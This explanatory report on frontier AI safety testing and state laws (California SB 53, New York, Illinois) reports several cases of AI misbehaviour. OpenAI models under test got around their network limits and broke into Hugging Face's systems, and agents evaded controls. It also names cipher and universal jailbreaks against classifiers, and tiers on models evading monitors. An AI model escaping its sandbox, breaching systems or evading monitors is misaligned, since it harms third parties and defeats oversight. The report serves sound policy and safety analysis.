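# Internal and External Safety Testing and Guardrails in Frontier AI Governance

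## What internal and external mean in AI safety testing

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and testing practices that address severe risks from the most capable AI models. Those risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws identify them by the computing power they use in training, and often by revenue.

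Much of what the public knows about a developer's safety work comes from its safety framework and its system cards. A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and what safeguards follow. A system card, which the developer publishes with a particular model, reports that model's tests, known risks and safeguards.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international codes and voluntary commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis that runs through June 2026. It found four obligations in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. The company assesses and mitigates risks internally and publishes the framework for outside readers. A law can require publication and still let the developer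 decide what the assessment and mitigation consist of.

Debates about that gap lean heavily on the words "internal" and "external", which carry three separate meanings.

### Who tests, where the model runs, and whom the duty serves

"Internal" and "external" can describe who runs a test. Company staff run internal tests, and third-party assessors run external ones. These assessors are organisations outside the developer that test models, audit compliance or investigate incidents.

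Internal and external can also describe where a model operates. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the model is ever released. Researchers disagree about this definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits it to systems available only within the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that limit and counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Under the narrower definition, a company's in-house agents would no longer count as internal deployment once the model went on sale, even though their permissions had not changed.

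The remaining meaning concerns a duty's purpose, which can be internal (getting the company to find and fix problems) or external (informing regulators, customers or researchers about them).

"Internal testing" might therefore mean testing by employees, testing of a model in use at the company, or testing whose results stay within the company. It is clearer to specify whether the company or outsiders do the testing, whether the model is deployed internally or released, and whether the work is for the company's own process or for outside readers. The table gives an example of each combination that matters in practice.

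| Who tests | Where the model runs | Whom the work serves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Inside the company | Its own process | Engineers try to get a coding agent past its monitor before colleagues may use it |
| Company | Inside the company | Outside readers | A developer sends California a confidential quarterly summary of risks from internal use, a duty Kwon and Casper describe |
| Company | Released product | Its own process | Staff review flagged conversations and tighten a filter |
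| Company | Released product | Outside readers | The developer publishes a system card |
| Outsider | Inside the company | The company's process | An assessor attacks the monitors on in-house agents and reports the holes to the developer |
| Outsider | Product nearing release | The company's process | Government testers probe unreleased filters, and the developer repairs them |
| Outsider | Released product | Outside readers | A university group tests a public chatbot and publishes the results |

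The table has no row for outsiders who examine models inside the company and then report to the public, a combination that barely existed before 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first "embedded assessment" to March 2026. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

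### One model from training to monitoring

Suppose a developer builds a general-purpose model called Juniper, which it plans to sell as a chatbot and as a coding agent. (Juniper is imaginary.)

During Juniper's training, older models write code and generate some of the training data. If one of them were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could insert exploitable flaws into the code or poison the data. Guardrails are technical or procedural limits on what a model or product does. At this stage they are mostly procedural, and might include expert review of every change to the training pipeline, logging, or restrictions on which systems the older models can access. Outsiders would normally see nothing, because news of a new training run is commercially sensitive.

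A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with some safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" variant, built to comply with any request.

The test may miss one of Juniper's abilities, or the developer may have set the wrong threshold for concern. The test itself can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Juniper's testers could remove the guardrails within the model, such as its refusals, and still keep several around it: a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a block on network traffic, a monitor on the agent's actions, and a person able to stop the run.

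Some outsiders can examine the model at this point, while the public usually waits for the system card. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments says that an assessor usually queries a saved version of the model through a programming interface, without access to the systems around it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors who receive non-public information mostly test capabilities and, increasingly, propensities, such as whether a model tends to deceive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for giving assessors more information, including the developer's own results, its methods and details of its safeguards, because these could expose blind spots in the company's testing.

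Juniper does well, and staff start using it before customers can. It can now read proprietary code, launch training runs and call other AI systems. Kwon and Casper observe that companies accept weaker safeguards in this setting because they control the environment and the users are employees. But an employee with the right permissions could steer the system towards harm, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction, and the model might also circumvent oversight unprompted. Risk can also build up slowly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, though no single change was large enough to meet the company's own test for a new disclosure.

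The guardrails for internal deployment include narrow permissions, human approval for changes to live systems, a list of prohibited uses, and monitors that flag suspicious actions. Outsiders get none of the information they could gather from a product on the market. California and New York receive periodic confidential summaries, and everyone else depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

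A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections prevent or detect harmful behaviour. For Juniper, the testers restore the refusals and add classifiers, which are smaller models that screen inputs and outputs, then attack the whole system. The result matters most if the capability evaluation found something dangerous, because a model that cannot help build a weapon needs less protection against requests to do so. A pass can mislead if the attackers lacked skill or time, or if the version they attacked differs from the one released.

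There is good evidence that outside testers find weaknesses in developers' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on disclosure that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK and US government AI institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The government testers found several weaknesses, including ways to get requests past the filters by writing them in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the protections across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The same kind of test works on the guardrails around internal deployment. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for in-house agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer that evaluates safeguards only on the release version will not find vulnerabilities in these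 internal systems. Readers outside the company tend to learn little about safeguards because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, developers' claims about how well their mitigations work are often vague.

At release, the developer chooses who gets access and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. The safeguards for Juniper's customers include refusal training, content filters, usage rules and logged access. They also include product guardrails, which belong to one product or use rather than to the underlying model. The coding agent should have a permission check before it deletes files, while the chatbot needs a way to respond to a user in crisis. Tests of the underlying model do not show whether either of these works. Large-scale misuse is now possible, but outsiders can also see far more than before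 because they can read the system card and try the product themselves.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the model is in use. The developer looks for misuse, new jailbreaks and behaviour that its tests missed, and it can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors also find evidence of problems, whether or not the company wants them to. Authorities learn of critical safety incidents, which are events that a frontier AI law defines as serious enough to require a report. The developer itself does nearly all the monitoring of the copies of Juniper used inside the company.

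Outsiders can see the most of a model after release, when the most guardrails are on, and the least during training and internal deployment, when the model may have fewer restrictions and more access.

### The regulatory tools

Legislators can act on any of these stages, and they have several instruments for doing so.

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information or give it to a regulator. Under such a duty, Juniper's developer would have to report the jailbreak tests it ran, but it might not have to run any particular test. The developer can report in a document it already produces. For example, the law firm ZwillGen advises that a system card can satisfy some of the reporting requirements of SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

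A process duty is a legal duty to carry out specified internal work, such as testing, mitigation, monitoring or review. The developer would have to run jailbreak tests and act on what they found, even if nobody outside ever read the results. Legal scholars know a close relative of this tool as management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer described it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) as an alternative to prescribing a technology or fixing a level of performance. As Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, explain it, the firm writes its own plan for finding and monitoring risks, puts protective procedures in place and documents what it changes, and auditors may check the plan. (The "guardrails" of their title are fixed legal rules, which they think suit AI badly. They expect companies to go on installing technical guardrails of their own.)

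A performance standard sets a result that the firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how. For Juniper, it might be a maximum success rate for a defined set of attacks. Performance standards work well for products with one job. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake. They consider such standards much harder to use for general-purpose models, whose harmful outputs are too numerous and too hard to define in advance.

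Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission before releasing a model, or even before training it. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS. The United States has no licensing statute for frontier models, but a June 2026 executive order set up a formally voluntary testing programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a licensing regime in practice, noting that the government had since revoked public access to one Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to restrict another model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also describes a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration has not published.

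Under liability, a court makes the developer pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. But the victim has to show what went wrong, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence.

### Does disclosure neglect internal work or improve it?

Recent US state laws rely mainly on disclosure, and critics make a serious case that this neglects internal work. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York tie public transparency reports to external release, and that the confidential reports on internal use are summaries that cannot be independently checked against the underlying data. A developer could meet every deadline by accurately describing a weak testing programme. The July 2026 incident strengthened this criticism. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*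 that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had once opposed the law it now wanted strengthened.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it improves internal safety work. A regulator that does not yet know which tests are worth requiring may lock in bad ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a solution in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check the claims, and later laws build on what everyone has learned. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise treats disclosure as groundwork for future policy. Publication may also change behaviour directly. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company that has described its practices has more reason to follow them, that outsiders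 can spot where it falls short, and that competitors can be embarrassed into catching up. An analysis in Lawfare adds that SB 53 compels openness from developers that had not offered it, whereas companies such as Anthropic were already publishing detailed risk assessments.

These positions are closer than they sound, because Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be California's final step and that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment. The main disagreement is over whether publication by itself improves internal practice, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the argument. The successes that Charnock and colleagues cite, the repaired classifiers and the holes found in Anthropic's monitoring, came from outsiders who had access to non-public systems and attacked them, so they support inspection more than publication. Process duties have some support from other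 industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking mandatory planning to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. Regulators can count emissions and cases of food poisoning, but they have no comparable measure of a catastrophe that has not happened, so it would be harder to tell whether a mandatory AI safety process was reducing risk or only producing paperwork.

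## Laws that rely on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of three state laws that regulate frontier developers mainly by making them publish information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that reuse many of its definitions. Whether such a law neglects internal safety work depends on what it requires companies to do before they publish, and SB 53 lets companies decide most of that themselves.

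### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by further training an older model. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

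Commentators disagree about whether any company has crossed the computing threshold. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critique of the law, asserts that no current model has crossed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, treats OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to the law. This second reading fits the law's text better, because the law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

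The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form does not count. A chatbot that harmed a thousand users in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, since no single incident would be large enough.

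Large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects. Several concern testing and its consequences: the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its review of both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and its use of third parties. Others include incident response, internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief would need to run the model). The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

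Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. Smaller frontier developers report basic product information, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Companies decide in their own frameworks how much a model must change before it needs a new report.

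A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. The statute assigns no one to check whether the redactions were necessary.

SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The ban extends to large developers' statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban applies to voluntary statements as well as required ones, so a chief executive who exaggerated the company's safeguards in an interview could break it.

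The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a compliant document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and avoid misleading statements, but this clause sets no fine for breaking those rules. The maximum fine per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

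Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries.

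### What the company still decides

According to the same committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Suppose the developer of Juniper, the imaginary model from the previous section, wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 does not specify which test to run, whether to switch off the model's refusals first, how long the testers should spend or what expertise they need. The developer also chooses the score that counts as dangerous.

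Suppose Juniper exceeds that score. The developer has to include the result in its published summary, but SB 53 does not itself prohibit releasing the model. Releasing it would be illegal only if doing so broke a promise in the developer's own framework, which the law makes binding, such as a promise not to release any model above the threshold. If the framework only required senior managers to consider the result, they could do so and still release Juniper.

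Legislators knew they were leaving this gap. They wrote in the Act's opening findings that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the Act imposes no general duty to take such care.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, the legislature had passed a bill that imposed such a duty. SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The table compares SB 53 with the final text of the earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

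| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer adopts a testing procedure before training starts, assesses the model before use or release, and records the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | The developer describes its approach to testing and publishes summaries of the results |
| Release after a bad result | The developer may not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition beyond the developer's own framework |
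| Audits | An independent auditor checks compliance every year from 2026 | The developer describes how it uses third parties, but need not use any |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to halt training and every copy of the model that it controls | No requirement |
| Access to unredacted documents | The Attorney General can ask for the safety protocol and audit report | The developer keeps them for five years |

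SB 1047 did not name a test or set a pass mark either. The developer would still have designed the testing procedure, but it would have had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to account for changes after training, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards, and state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check whether staff had followed them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from a database of AI legislation, lists the factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Companies would have made the first judgment about what was safe enough, and a court could have overruled them.

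The release clause also applied to any use of a model beyond training and evaluation, so Juniper's developer would have had to finish its assessment before employees could use Juniper for ordinary coding. SB 53, by contrast, requires its transparency report only when a company makes the model available to outsiders.

SB 1047 and SB 53 also differed in their enforcement powers. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill covered newly trained models only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum first penalty for such a model would have exceeded $10 million. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, which can stop a dangerous release before it does harm. SB 53's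 penalty clause provides only for fines.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. SB 53 does little to address his objection about size, since it keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue test. It differs more from the vetoed bill in what it requires of the companies it covers.

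### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky releases. The Act also once contained an audit requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 met her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law. The Act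 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Lawyers and policy researchers describe the remaining differences inconsistently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. Kodama and Chen, writing before Hochul signed the amendments, report that New York wants more detailed frameworks, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* likewise says developers must describe their safety plans in detail. Both accounts could be right if the two states require the same subjects but New York expects more detail on each. How much more may depend on a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the law and can issue rules. Fees from developers will fund the office, which will also publish an annual report on AI safety.

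That rulemaking power is probably New York's most important addition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes parts of the final Act as a marked departure from California's law, even though key definitions now match. California originally planned to let its Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, then replaced that power with annual recommendations from its Department of Technology. If California officials find the published frameworks too vague, they can sue when a framework fails to comply with the statute, or ask the legislature for a better statute. New York's office may be able to clarify the requirements itself, but it has not yet shown how much it will do so.

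Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement with the state start in 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in 2028.

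The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but contains nothing about the model's safety, so it is closer to a company registration than a licence. The Senate's text also raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to check.

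The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with transparency from California, an oversight office from New York and an audit from Illinois. That description fits the result, but the legislative history suggests bargaining as much as design, since California and New York each considered audits and dropped them. In all three states the company still writes the framework and chooses the tests.

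### How publication is supposed to improve safety

Supporters of disclosure expect that when companies publish what they do, outsiders will compare them, and customers, investors, employees and officials will put pressure on the ones that do badly. They also expect legislators to use what they learn to write better rules. The law firm Akerman likens SB 315 to federal securities law, under which companies publish information and the public judges it. This sequence is plausible, but it can fail at any step.

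Disclosure helps only if a developer has something informative to disclose. The Assembly committee's analysis compares frontier developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison supports disclosure when a company has already discovered a danger, but it is less helpful when the company has not looked or has run only an easy test. A developer that tests rigorously may even look worse than one that tests lightly, because it has more problems to report. The ban on misleading statements restrains lying and selective reporting, but it does not require developers to run harder tests.

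SB 53 does not create a common measure for comparing models. If one company reports that its model stayed below a "high" biological threshold and another reports that its model stayed below "level 3", a reader cannot tell which model is safer without knowing how each company defined its threshold and how hard the testers tried. The Assembly committee warns that model cards vary so much in depth that they can make some models falsely appear safer. Illinois's machine-readable summaries would make the documents easier to collect, but the underlying tests could still differ.

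Pressure is likely to be weak where customers do not bear the risk. Someone who buys a coding agent cares whether it deletes the wrong file, but has much less reason to switch products over a small chance that the model might help a stranger cause a pandemic, most of whose victims would never have used the model. Investors might care more, because a disaster could ruin the company, but they also profit if it releases models sooner. Employees may be the best source of pressure, because they know what the published summary leaves out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, though lawmakers removed contractors from that protection.

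In the final step, somebody must collect the evidence and use it to improve the rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals of incidents. Neither has an explicit duty to compare the companies' tests and recommend the best ones. The Illinois Senate's text calls for a broader annual report from 2029, covering relevant safety information and recommended changes to the Act. New York's office can issue rules based on what it learns, so the final step looks most likely to happen there.

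### Measured effects in other fields

Disclosure laws in other fields have produced mixed results. The best-known study, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), examines the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

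*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, undermined that finding, using more hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent benefit.

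Evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. A 1996 US law made water suppliers send customers annual reports that included any violations of water standards. Bennear and Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

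The water result supports the idea that publication can change behaviour, but SB 53 lacks much of what may have made disclosure work in that case. Water regulators had already defined violations, and exceeding the limits was illegal whether or not customers found out. Households could understand the reports and were drinking the water. SB 53 requires publication but sets no common limit, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a result is bad.

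### The Stanford critique and the Carnegie defence

*California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it prevents catastrophe. The law does not define an adequate assessment, mandate a testing method or stop the release of a model that fails. A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, calls the result "disclosure of intentions" and adds that the law requires neither an independent audit nor the ability to shut a model down.

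The statute supports the core of this criticism, but parts of it go too far. Large developers must publish summaries of their results as well as their plans, and they face fines if they break their own frameworks, so a published intention has some legal force. The critique also wrongly describes SB 1047 as banning the release of models that failed "defined safety tests". The bill defined no tests. It would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, leaving companies and courts to decide what was unreasonable.

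The critique's evidence from other fields is also weak. It cites the failure of financial disclosure to prevent the 2008 crash and of nutrition labels to solve obesity, but a rule can reduce a problem without eliminating it, as the water study suggests. The numerical scores, which average 1.75 out of 5, measure SB 53 against a broad checklist that includes the handling of training data, which the law was not meant to cover. They summarize what the law omits and do not estimate how much it improves safety.

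The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* offers the most developed defence of these laws, arguing that what companies disclose now can inform better rules later. Legislating early risks producing poor rules, but waiting to learn more leaves society exposed, a problem Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They note that in the year after SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became documented concerns as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A legislature that had set mandatory tests in 2025 might have focused on chatbot responses and neglected the actions of agents. On this view, companies should design the tests for now because they have much of the technical expertise.

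A related argument for narrow rules is that they are clearer. Hochul's complaint about broad duties without enough specificity applies equally to SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard. A developer could not have known in advance where a court would draw that line, and a court might have drawn it with hindsight after a disaster. A duty to publish a document by a certain date is much easier to follow and enforce. Narrow coverage also spares smaller companies, which is an aim stated in SB 53's findings. However, the clearest duties in the law are also the ones least directly connected to whether a model is safe.

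The Carnegie defence is persuasive on why California should not have set a single test in 2025, but less so on SB 53 as written, because the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Lawmakers removed audits, the most direct means of verification. Singer and colleagues consider even the level of detail in frameworks an open question that California has to settle during implementation.

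Their argument also gives a reason to require some internal work now. If disclosure is meant to build evidence, the evidence has to be good enough to learn from, and regulators will learn slowly from short summaries of tests that every company designs differently. SB 1047 contained a modest remedy, a requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Such a rule avoids locking in a bad method because it leaves the choice of test to the company, and it would let an auditor or regulator check whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or an easy test.

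## Rules on a company's internal safety process

SB 53's one duty beyond publication is that a large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it has written. This is a weak process duty because the company chooses the process and the state can punish it only for departing from it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stronger because it sets out the steps that a company's risk management should include, although the company still designs its own tests and decides how much risk to accept.

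### OpenAI's framework and its tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public framework summary that the EU Code calls for. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of rising capability for three of these categories.

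| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public resources do, or assists with known methods of attack | Removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from scaling up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
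| CBRN | Adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle itself when connected to equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when testers prompt it heavily | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

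OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence campaigns. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The published framework does not list particular safeguards for each tier, although press coverage has described it as doing so. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations tailored to the model's capability and deployment. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, the company will not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. Staff must also write down why they consider the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. But OpenAI does not state what level of risk is acceptable in each category, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold through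 "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability more closely than its new framework does. Under the older framework, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach, but it designates only the new one as its framework under SB 53. The company may therefore have no statutory duty to follow its firmer commitments.

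### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. As Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for its major releases since May (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). The cards instead applied the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, so the cards left out the danger that had become most prominent after the summer's incidents with escaped agents.

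OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework guided its approach to the most serious risks and that the Governance Framework explained how its practices matched the legal requirements.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the narrow point about tiers. In its framework, the company commits to estimating risk with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. A system card without tiers therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its own rules.

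The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. When large developers release a model, SB 53 separately requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports relevant tests, including one of whether the model circumvented controls in realistic computer environments, but the results don't show whether OpenAI placed the model in tier 1 or tier 3, or whether it made that judgment at all. The dispute is about disclosure if OpenAI made the judgment and left it out, but if it never made one, it may have failed to carry out its own process. Only someone with access to internal records could tell which happened.

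An earlier dispute, in February 2026, was also about wording. The Midas Project made a similar accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released without certain extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that a high cyber risk required those safeguards only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model, the same document in which it applied the rule.

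### The incentive to promise little

A company that must keep its promises has a reason to make fewer of them or to word them loosely. The developer of Juniper, for example, might promise not to release any model that completes more than 20 percent of the tasks in its cyberattack test, or it might promise to adopt appropriate safeguards in light of all the evidence. If Juniper completes 25 percent of the tasks and the company releases it anyway, the Attorney General can prove a breach of the first promise from the score alone. To prove a breach of the second, the state would have to show that the company's judgment was too poor to count as keeping the promise.

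Even a conscientious company might prefer flexible rules, because tests go out of date and a fixed score can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Flexible rules can also err on the side of caution. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But a careless company could adopt the same wording, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two companies apart.

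SB 53 constrains companies somewhat by requiring their frameworks to describe their thresholds and mitigations, but no California official approves a framework before it takes effect.

### Changing the rules

A company can also make a clear promise and later withdraw it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Few voluntary commitments in the industry were as specific.

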